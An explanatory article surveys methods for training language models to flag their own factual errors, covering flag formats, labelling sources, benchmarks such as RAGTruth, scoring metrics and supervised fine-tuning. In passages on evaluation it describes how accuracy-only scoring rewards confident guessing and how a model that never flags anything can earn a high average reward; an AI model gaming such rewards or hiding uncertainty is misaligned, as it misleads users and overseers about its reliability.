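# Training language models to flag their own factual errors

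## What it means for a model to flag its own errors

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Some of that text is false, and the false parts tend to read just like the true ones. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the document supplied with the question. One response is to train the model to flag the doubtful parts of its own output. A flag is any explicit signal that a claim may be wrong.

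The wording of a model's answer gives readers little warning that the answer is wrong, unless the model has had special training. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main subject removed. They then searched the answers for hedges such as "I think" or "might", and found none in 75.3% of the wrong answers. As a way to tell wrong answers from right ones, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and were told to be concise, which may have suppressed some hedging.

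### Forms of flag

Suppose a model is asked about Marie Curie and answers, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." The birth year is right, but she won that prize in 1911. The model could flag the error in several ways.

| Form of flag | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| List of false spans | The answer, then an entry: "1921", characters 81 to 84 |
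| Inline marker | "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 (uncertain)." |
| Confidence score after each sentence | A 10 after the sentence on her birth, a 2 after the sentence on the prize |
| Retraction in the running text | "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. No, that year is wrong." |
| Separate report | The answer unchanged, then a second output: "The year given for the chemistry prize is probably false." |

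A span, the most exact of these forms, is a continuous stretch of text that a list identifies by its first and last character. A sentence score is coarser, since the 2 applies to the whole sentence about the prize although only the year is wrong. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses sentence scores because they need no extra step to break the text into single claims, and because software can filter on a number without changing the wording. *LoGU* (2024) instead trains models to express doubt in words inside long answers, which is easy for people to read but harder for programs to process.

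The timing of a flag also affects how it can be used. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one model to give a single confidence score after its final answer and another to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning. The final score helps someone decide whether to trust the answer, but it can't show which step went wrong, and it comes after the answer is fixed. With a marker in the middle of the reasoning, a surrounding system can still look up the fact before the model answers. A retraction comes just after the false claim. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define it as the model immediately acknowledging that its answer is wrong, whether or not a correct answer follows, so the example in the table counts even though it never mentions 1911.

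### Errors against the world and errors against a source

Training or scoring a model's error flags first requires deciding what counts as an error. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, which is consistency with a given source or input. An answer can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. A model that copies "1921" from a faulty biography of Curie is faithful to its source but factually wrong.

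Many papers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. A checker can detect an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the output with the input, but needs outside information to detect an extrinsic one. Usage varies. *The Map of Misbelief*, for example, ties extrinsic hallucinations to failures of the model's own knowledge. It also argues that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the cause of an error with the standard for judging it.

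For flags, the standard an answer is judged against matters more in practice, because it determines what evidence the model can use. A model can flag a faithfulness error by comparing two texts in its input. To flag the Curie date with no document supplied, it has to rely on what it retains from training. A model that compares texts well may not recall facts well, so results from RAGTruth, a widely used dataset, may not carry over to errors like the Curie date. RAGTruth's human annotators marked hallucinated words in answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classes it with the benchmarks that test answers against a source.

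### Flagging one's own text and marking a finished one

Zhang and colleagues also named two settings that are easy to confuse. In free-form tagging, the model receives a question and writes the answer and its confidence scores in one pass. In iterative tagging, the model receives a finished answer and scores it sentence by sentence, given the question, the earlier sentences and its earlier scores. Iterative tagging makes comparisons between models fair because they all score the same text. If each model scored its own answer, the results would reflect both the quality of its flags and the difficulty of the text.

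Detection is closely related to iterative tagging. In detection, a model marks errors in a text that another system may have written. *SOPO* (2026) and *HARPO* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to train detectors and test them on RAGTruth. Much of the evidence about training models to flag errors comes from such work on finished text, where one set of human labels can be reused for any number of models. However, training a model to detect errors in finished text doesn't by itself make it report errors in its own writing.

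Models can be much worse at correcting their own errors than a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and kept everything else identical. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, the "blind spot", or relative drop in accuracy when the error was in the model's own answer, averaged 64.5%. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. But Tsui had inserted these errors. When models were shown errors they had made unaided, presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the blind spot probably overstates how much presenting an error as somebody else's would help by itself.

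Yang and Jia dealt with the knowledge problem by keeping only wrong answers that the model itself contradicted under separate questioning. For instance, a model might name a politician as a native of New York City, then give another birthplace when asked directly. Among three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best retracted about 26% of these answers on one dataset, and the worst retracted 1.5% on another. Yang and Jia did not test reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, but they note that these models retract often.

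A model may be better at detecting errors in another model's text than the model that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to find false spans from a model's internal activations. When a second model processed the text, probes on its activations could match or beat probes on the original model's activations at locating where a false span began, even when the second model was smaller. The models were small and the probes produced no written flags. Still, the result is a reason for caution about detection scores, because a model can mark errors well without privileged access to the process that produced them.

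### Flagging, erring less and abstaining

Suppose further training changes the model's answer about Curie. If the model now writes 1911, it errs less. If it writes that it does not know the year, it abstains. If it still writes 1921 but attaches a score of 2, it flags the error. All three changes prevent a confident false statement, but flagging leaves the claim in the text, where the reader can check it.

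Zhang and colleagues build this separation into their training. Their confidence reward penalises a false sentence only when the model gives it high confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a model to abstain, using a reward for outputting "I don't know". The size of the reward controls how much accuracy the model gives up for fewer wrong answers.

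Published error rates often don't distinguish abstaining from flagging errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports 75% wrong answers for o4-mini and 26% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly (22% against 24%) but declined to answer 52%, against 1% for the older model. Nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came from abstention, and none of these figures measures how often either model flagged its errors.

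Results from free-form tagging can be misread in a similar way. Because the model writes both the sentences and the scores, it can bring them into agreement by writing safer sentences. Zhang and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well be one for users. But a better free-form result can then come partly from making fewer errors, whereas results on fixed text measure only how well the model flags errors.

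### Why ordinary training produces few flags

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If we treat a year as one token, a model might follow "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" with "1911" at a probability of 0.5 and "1921" at 0.2. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "1921", the reader sees the year but not its probability. Researchers call the model, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, a policy.

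The first stage of training, pretraining, fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The text isn't labeled true or false, so this stage doesn't teach the model to flag errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting the probabilities well produces some errors even when the text has none. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

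Pretraining gives a model some information it can use to flag its errors. Kalai and colleagues reprint a measurement of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in which the pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning the probabilities it assigned to answers matched how often those answers were correct. Later training can weaken that match.

They argue that false answers survive the later stages because of how tests are scored. Most popular tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A model that admits uncertainty therefore ranks below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who select models on accuracy will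 tend to keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, the deduction is 1 point, so the 20% guess now earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" is the better choice.

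*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, adds an experiment that tests a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under a score that deducts 1 point per error, it raised the result from 0.05 to 0.28.

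The arithmetic applies to abstention, and flags are scored a little differently. A grader that reads only the answer gives "1921" the same mark with or without a low confidence score beside it. The flag doesn't change the score, so training doesn't encourage the model to produce it, let alone to put it in the right place. If the grader treats a hedged answer as no answer, the flag lowers the score by the full 0.2.

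Besides incentives, training data probably also affects whether a model corrects itself. Tsui counted words that often open a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in public datasets of example answers that developers use for training. In the ordinary datasets the median example contained none, while in two datasets of reasoning-model output the medians were 30 and 170. A model has little chance to learn self-correction from the ordinary datasets. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Training on their choices can also teach a model not to express uncertainty.

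### Putting the flag into the training objective

To get reliable flags, developers have to reward them in training or include them in the examples the model learns to imitate. A rollout is one complete output the model produces during training, such as the answer about Curie together with its flags. A reward is a number that a program or a second model assigns to the rollout, perhaps high when the flagged span is "1921" and low when it is "Warsaw". Training is on-policy when it uses outputs the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the outputs come from an earlier stage or from elsewhere.

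Most work on flags uses one of three families of objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce, token by token, example texts that already contain the correct flags. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For example, a pair might contain the same two sentences about Curie, with scores of 10 and 2 in one version and 10 and 9 in the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same question, computes a reward for each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

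## Labels, benchmarks and scores

Training a model to flag errors requires labels that mark claims, sentences or spans as correct or incorrect. These labels determine which flags the training reinforces. They can come from people, from a strong model that checks claims against evidence, from errors that developers insert, or from the model being trained. These sources differ greatly in cost, and all of them produce some wrong labels.

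### Human annotation

RAGTruth's annotators checked six models' answers to each prompt and sorted the hallucinated spans into four types. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists these as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. In an example that *LettuceDetect* (2025) reprints, the annotators marked "highest 75%" in an answer as an evident conflict with the source's "lowest 75% or highest 25%".

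Labeling hallucinations is slow because someone has to compare each answer with its source. RAGTruth used two annotators per answer. According to a summary by Cobus Greyling, they agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but span-level agreement was only 78.8%. A third review settled large differences.

Two annotators can also miss the same error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, a later re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Some of that tenfold rise may come from a stricter reading of the sources or from splitting long spans into short ones, but it is too large to ignore. Yu and colleagues then re-annotated the RAGTruth test set. A language model disagreed with the original label on 1,546 answers, about 58% of the total, and two of the authors reviewed each one. The number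 of hallucination cases grew by a factor of 1.68. They left the other answers unchanged after a spot check of 70 found more than 98% of the labels correct, so an error that both the original annotators and the language model missed would usually remain unlabelled.

Annotators still make errors after training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether a source supported each sentence of an answer. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. A dataset with one annotator per sentence could therefore have close to a quarter of its labels wrong.

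### Fact-checking by a strong model

Human labels exist only for text that somebody has already read, so a program has to label the new answers a model writes throughout its training. Zhang and colleagues use a typical pipeline. For each subject, it collects either the Wikipedia page or the top ten Google results as evidence. GPT-4o then uses the evidence to give each sentence of the answer a factuality score from 0 to 10.

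To test the pipeline, two people scored 312 sentences under the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical. It was 0.91 between the two people and 0.88 between GPT-4o and their average, which is close to human consistency. However, a correlation of ranks would not detect a constant bias, such as GPT-4o scoring every sentence one point too high.

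A sentence can mix true and false claims, so some pipelines first split the text into single claims. Yu and colleagues do this, then compare each claim with overlapping chunks of the source and finally with the whole source. The last comparison is needed when the evidence for a claim is scattered. In their example, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. The source gives the length of the extension in one place and the conditions in others, so no single chunk supports the claim, although the whole text does.

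Training labels can also differ noticeably depending on which model does the checking. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, their pipeline caught 98% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++, up from 72%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 81%.

For short questions, the usual evidence for a label is a reference answer stored with the question. The instructions given to the checking model can matter more than its ability. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares human and automatic labels for 900 answers by three small models. Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born, the reference is "Warsaw" and the model answers "Warsaw, in 1867". The year is correct but absent from the reference. A checker told to look for support in the reference will label the answer a hallucination,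 while one told to look for false statements will not.

GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B as hallucinated when it was instructed to look for support. Valjakka and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two sets of labels match completely. GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.02 with this instruction and 0.62 when it was instructed to look only for contradictions and false details. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it had interpreted the first instruction more leniently. Two human annotators reached 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers.

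Methods that use less compute did worse. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference, reached 0.35 to 0.47 with its threshold chosen on separate data. Such labels can distort comparisons between detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a detector that used only the length of a Llama model's answers scored 0.76 on one set of open questions under ROUGE labels and 0.69 under labels from a language model. The ROUGE labels inflated its score because a long answer overlaps less with a short reference whether or not it is true.

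### Errors inserted on purpose

A developer who inserts an error into a correct text knows where it is, so nobody has to label it. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates this process, starting from 4,500 Wikipedia documents. One model writes a task about each document and another answers it. The pipeline then damages some of the examples. It may replace "red rose" with "pink rose", break one step in a chain of reasoning, or delete the source passage that the answer relied on, which leaves the answer unchanged but unsupported.

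A label could be wrong because the original answer already contained an error or because the change happened to leave it true. Liu and colleagues therefore had four models check each label, two of them specialised fact-checkers. This produced 18,453 examples, 5,999 of them with a hallucination, and required only computing time. Some of the changes are debatable as errors, such as turning "3,900 people" into "nearly 4,000 people", which is not strictly faithful to the source but would be acceptable to many readers.

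Checking labels with a second model can remove a lot of data. To build one of its test sets, *SOPO* started from 1,000 worked mathematics problems with a label on every step and kept only the 614 where Claude 4.6 Sonnet agreed with every label. Agreement makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the filter probably removed many of the hard problems.

A larger concern is that inserted errors may not resemble real ones. Models tend to make mistakes where they know little, whereas a pipeline inserts errors wherever its instructions direct. Writing errors on request can also leave patterns in the text. *The Illusion of Progress* found patterns in answer length in HaluEval, a dataset whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, so a detector might do well there partly by responding to length. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on HaluEval and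 the medical dataset MedHallu, and they acknowledge that the detectors may have learned patterns specific to those datasets.

Inserted errors can be hard to spot, however. Pandit and colleagues ran a fact-checking model on roughly the hardest third of their MedHallu examples, and on wrong answers that a model had produced on its own to comparable questions. On average, the fact-checker gave the fabricated answers a 0.39 probability of being supported, against 0.25 for the natural ones. There is also some evidence that training on synthetic errors transfers to human labels. Mo, Vorontsov and Zang (2025), in *Team Cantharellus at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained a detector on synthetic errors and entered it in a competition scored on human annotations. Their average rank was 10th of 41 teams, which suggests that synthetic data is a usable starting point but not the best available.

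### The model's own judgement

The cheapest labels come from the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-4o too expensive to call for every rollout of their GRPO training, so they used a frozen copy of the model to check the sentences instead. The copy had the retrieved evidence, which makes the task easier than judging from memory. When they compared the two sources in their DPO experiments, training on the model's own labels gave slightly worse results than training on GPT-4o's, but better results than the strongest earlier method.

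Small models can be poor judges even with help. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had the reference answers and the better instructions but still failed to flag 85 of its own 134 wrong answers. It also failed to flag 117 of the 153 wrong answers from Mistral-7B, so the main cause seems to be weak judgement rather than a preference for its own text.

When a model labels its own claims without evidence or a reference, the labels reflect only what it already believes. Training on them might teach a model to express doubts it already has, but they don't identify false claims that it believes. The same limit applies to labels drawn from a model's internal activations.

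### The benchmarks

Some of the main benchmarks supply finished text with labels, and the others supply questions that a model answers from memory.

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers from passages, texts written from data | 15,090 training and 2,700 test answers | Spans marked by people |
| HaluEval | Question answering, summarisation, dialogue | 10,000 question-answering items in HaluBench | Hallucinated or not; ChatGPT wrote the false answers |
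| MedHallu | Medical question answering | 10,000 questions | Hallucinated or not; a model wrote the false answers |
| HaluBench | Question answering, including finance and medicine | About 14,900 answers | Hallucinated or not, from mixed sources |
| Mu-SHROOM | Answers to factual questions | 14 languages | Spans marked by several people |
| FActScore biographies | Long answers about people | 183 people | Wikipedia pages for checking |
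| LongFact | Long answers on 38 topics | 2,280 prompts | None; a checker searches the web |
| WildHallucinations | Long answers about things users asked chatbots about | 7,919 subjects | Web pages for checking |
| Long-form PopQA | Long answers about people, cities, films and companies | Varies by study | Wikipedia pages for checking |
| TriviaQA | Short trivia answers | About 95,000 questions | Reference answers |

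Most work on spans centres on RAGTruth. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public benchmark of answers from retrieved passages with human-marked spans fine enough to score single tokens. It covers everyday questions answered from retrieved web passages, summaries of news articles, and data-to-text descriptions of businesses based on Yelp records. *CORTEX* also used a dataset in which GPT-4o had labelled whole sentences, and counted every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the sentence about Curie's prize, this would mark 45 characters as false, although only the four in "1921" are.

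The six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers date from 2023. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part and 51.2% of those from the smallest Llama. Most of the labelled errors in that part come from weak models, and a detector that finds them may miss the rarer errors of a current model. *LEMON* (2026) added answers from three newer models, but a language model marked the spans in them, so they have the same problems as other automatic labels.

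Hallucinations are much more common in the dataset's data-to-text task than in its other tasks, so *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* warns that features of the task may correlate with the label. A detector could then raise its score by recognising Yelp records instead of detecting hallucinations. The dataset also holds only one answer per model and prompt, so an answer labelled as a hallucination may come from a model that usually gets that prompt right.

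HaluEval, MedHallu and HaluBench record only whether an answer is hallucinated, so they don't test whether a model can locate the error. Most of HaluBench also comes from HaluEval. Liu and colleagues count 10,000 items from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and 1,000 each from FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA. HaluBench therefore tests a detector trained on HaluEval mostly on familiar material, and only the scores on the other sets give much evidence of how it handles new domains.

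In all of these sets except RAGTruth, about half of the answers are false. A detector can look far better on such a set than in use, where false answers may be rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If half of all answers are false, 80% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are false, about 17% of its flags are correct.

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which 43 teams marked hallucinated spans in the output of general-purpose models. Unlike RAGTruth, it judges text against facts about the world, with Wikipedia as the reference. ODESIA's catalogue entry *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025) lists two kinds of label, hard and soft. A hard label shows whether a character belongs to a hallucination. A soft label gives the share of annotators who marked the character, so one that three of five people marked gets 0.6.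 Soft labels preserve disagreement that a majority vote would hide. Like RAGTruth, Mu-SHROOM tests only whether systems can mark hallucinations in finished text.

Benchmarks for long answers have no labels beforehand because the model writes the text itself. A fact-checker has to label each new answer, so studies with different checkers can get different scores on identical text. Zhang and colleagues trained on 80% of WildHallucinations and used the biographies and PopQA only for testing, to test whether confidence scores carry over to other subjects. Nearly all of the questions call for a description of a person, place or thing, so they give little information about flags in advice, explanations or calculations. The evidence used for checking also has gaps, so a checker that relies on one Wikipedia page may count a true but obscure detail as false.

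TriviaQA avoids most of the problems with long text because each answer is a single fact with a stored reference answer. It suits tests of one confidence score or one marker per answer, but it cannot test whether a model can find a false claim among several true ones.

### Scoring spans

The standard score for spans is span-F1. Let *G* be the set of characters that the annotators marked and *P* the set that the model marked. Precision is the share of the model's marked characters that are truly hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated characters that the model marked:

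precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|  recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a false span has 20 characters and the model marks 30, of which 15 fall inside the false span. Precision is 15/30 = 0.5, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. *FunghiFunghi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Ballout, Jansma and colleagues, 2025) describes the related score that Mu-SHROOM uses, intersection over union. This score divides the overlap by the number of characters that are in the false span, marked by the model, or both. Here it is 15/35, or about 0.43.

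When an error is short, F1 is very sensitive to where the model starts and ends its flag. The false year "1921" has four characters. If the model marks "in 1921", it gets an F1 of 0.73. If it marks the whole 45-character sentence, it gets 0.16, although a reader would find that flag nearly as useful. Two models that notice errors equally well can therefore score very differently if one marks phrases and the other marks sentences.

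The overall score also depends on how a study combines results across tasks. The standard RAGTruth protocol pools the characters from all tasks and computes a single F1. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead averaged the F1 scores of the three tasks, and tested on 875 question-answering items instead of the official 900. When *SOPO* recalculated its result for a 7-billion-parameter model under the standard protocol, the score rose from 55.9 to 56.9. Some published improvements are not much larger than this one-point difference.

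Scoring by precision alone favours a model that rarely flags errors. Su and colleagues report that the reasoning model QwQ-32B reached 61% precision on data-to-text while finding under 8% of the hallucinated characters. A model that flags nothing makes no false alarms, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to count.

Averaging scores over individual answers can hide a model's failure to flag any errors. Many training rewards give full marks when neither the annotators nor the model marks anything in an answer. In RAGTruth's question-answering test set, 740 of the 900 answers contain no marked hallucination. A model that never flags anything would therefore earn an average reward of 0.82, but its span-F1 over the whole set would be 0.

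A case-level score measures only whether the model recognised that an answer contains some hallucination, so it can rank systems differently from span-F1. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, given a direct prompt, with LettuceDetect, a small model trained to mark hallucinated tokens. GPT-4o mini often recognised that something was wrong but marked the wrong words, so it had a higher case-level F1 than LettuceDetect (0.73 against 0.37) but a lower span-F1 (0.08 against 0.24).

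Missing labels distort all of these scores. When a model flags a real error that the annotators overlooked, the flag is scored as a false alarm. On RAGTruth's original labels, *SOPO* lists span-level precision of 65% and recall of 54% for the larger LettuceDetect model. On the re-annotated test set, Yu and colleagues measured 73% precision and 29% recall for LettuceDetect, though they may have used a different version. More of its flags were correct than the original labels suggested, but it also missed far more errors. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's training labels, so it may have learned to miss the same kinds of errors as the annotators.

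This makes comparisons with general models uncertain. *SOPO* reports that GPT-5 has a precision of only 31% and a recall of 71% on the original labels, but some of its apparent false alarms could be real errors. Small models trained on RAGTruth beat GPT-5 by a wide margin on this benchmark, which may be partly because they have learned the annotators' habits.

### Scoring confidence

Confidence scores need other measures, because a score can be partly right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct claim as 1 and a wrong claim as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a wrong claim a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for a confidence of 0.2.

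Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into groups with similar confidence. For each group, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct claims, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A well-calibrated model scores close to 0.

AUROC measures how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

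Suppose four of ten claims are correct. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.8 to five of the claims, three of which are correct, and 0.4 to the other five, one of which is correct. Model B assigns 0.4 to all ten.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

For model A, the three correct claims at 0.8 add 3 × 0.04 to the Brier sum and the two wrong ones add 2 × 0.64. At 0.4, the correct claim adds 0.36 and the four wrong ones add 4 × 0.16. The total is 2.4, or 0.24 per claim. Model A's confidence is 0.2 too high in both groups, so its ECE is 0.20. Model B gives every claim a score of 0.4, and 40% of its claims are correct, so its ECE is perfect. But its scores are useless as flags because they are the same for correct and wrong claims.

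On WildHallucinations, Zhang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 6.0% for an untrained Llama-3-8B, against 21.5% for an established method that compares many sampled answers. But the untrained model's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.09 with the factuality of the sentences, compared with 0.57 for the sampling method's scores. The untrained model probably gave high scores to nearly every sentence, which kept its calibration error low because most sentences in the dataset were true. On the biographies, its calibration error rose to 24.1%.

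Zhang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation instead of AUROC because their fact-checker returns grades from 0 to 10, and AUROC needs labels that are either true or false. They also used a version of ECE adapted to graded labels. A method that does well on only one of these measures may still produce poor flags.

In free-form tagging, each model scores its own text, which can change which method looks better. When all models scored the same WildHallucinations answers, the DPO-trained model had a higher Spearman correlation than the GRPO-trained one (0.60 against 0.57). When each model wrote its own answers, GRPO was ahead (0.63 against 0.62). The differences are small, but the change in order could come from differences in the text rather than in judgement.

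### Scoring markers

A marker such as "(uncertain)" is either present or absent, so it can be scored by recall and precision. Recall is the share of wrong answers that are marked, and precision is the share of marked answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and marks 20, of which 15 are wrong. Its recall is 15/30 = 50% and its precision is 15/20 = 75%.

If 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, the model can mark all of its errors by marking every answer, but only 30% of its markers will be justified. Markers placed at random would do equally well on average, so 30% is the baseline for the share of justified markers. This baseline changes when training makes the model more accurate. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, it would be 10%. The share of justified markers can therefore fall after training even if the model has not become worse at recognising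 its errors.

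## Supervised fine-tuning on flagged text

The most direct way to train a model to flag errors is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on target texts that contain the flags. Developers also use SFT to turn pretrained models into chatbots, so training a model to flag errors requires new target texts but not a new training method.

### The loss on one example

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

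Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to the target token *tᵢ* given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over the *n* tokens that count towards the loss. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, and the loss grows as the probability falls.

Suppose the prompt is "Who was Marie Curie?" and the target is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921 (uncertain)." The model reads the prompt, but the prompt's tokens usually don't count toward the loss, because the aim isn't to teach the model to write questions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), for instance, counts only the answer and the words that express certainty. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. A marker with a probability of only 0.05 adds 3.00, so it has a much larger effect on the update. The target also teaches the model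 where flags don't belong. A full stop follows "1867", so training lowers the probability of a marker there.

However, if the loss includes the words of the answer, training also makes the wrong year, "1921", more probable. A developer can leave those words out of the loss or put the correct year before the marker. Detection avoids this problem because the finished answer is part of the prompt and the loss includes only the flags.

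### Building the targets

RAGTruth's human-marked spans can serve as training targets for detection. Su and colleagues trained models to write out the false segments, and software then found each segment's position in the answer. This method raised the average span-F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 16.0 to 50.1.

A fact-checker can supply the labels for training a model to flag its own answers. The supervised version of LOVEC writes GPT-4o's score for each sentence into the answer. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) uses simpler verdicts of right or wrong. The pretrained model answers each question, and Llama3-405B compares the answer with reference material. HALT then deletes false statements from biographies. In mathematics, where each step depends on the previous ones, it replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here".

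Training Llama3-70B on such targets raised the share of correct statements and steps from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and code. But the answers contained on average only 25% of what a complete answer needed, so much of the gain came from saying less. A variant of *HALT* comes closer to flagging because it keeps the whole answer and marks the first wrong step and all later ones as "Uncertain". Correctness improved about as much as in the main version when the evaluation excluded the marked steps, and the answers were about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning when it ignored the markers. The experiment left out biographies, where a model could keep adding uncertain statements without limit.

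In a check against human labels, the evaluator's verdicts were wrong for about 3% of the statements in biographies but about 15% of the lines of code.

*R-Tuning* is an earlier and simpler method for short questions. The pretrained model answers every training question once. The fine-tuning target is always the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is 100% when the model is more confident in every correct answer than in any wrong one. On multiple-choice questions from subjects left out of training, their 13-billion-parameter model scored 77%, against 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. But on one set of short factual questions, also from unseen subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75%, against 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

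A variant works without reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and marks as unsure the half of the questions whose answers disagree most. The one-half cutoff is arbitrary, and a strong model would learn to doubt many answers that it usually gets right. Both versions also offer only two levels of confidence.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, extended the use of a model's own uncertainty to long answers. They kept human-written answers intact and added a closing "reflection" that listed the claims the model was least certain about, based on the probabilities it assigned to them. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of uncertain claims that the model listed and the share of certain claims that it left out. In most settings the trained model scored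 59% to 72%, compared with 50% for chance, so it had learned to recognise its own uncertainty to some extent.

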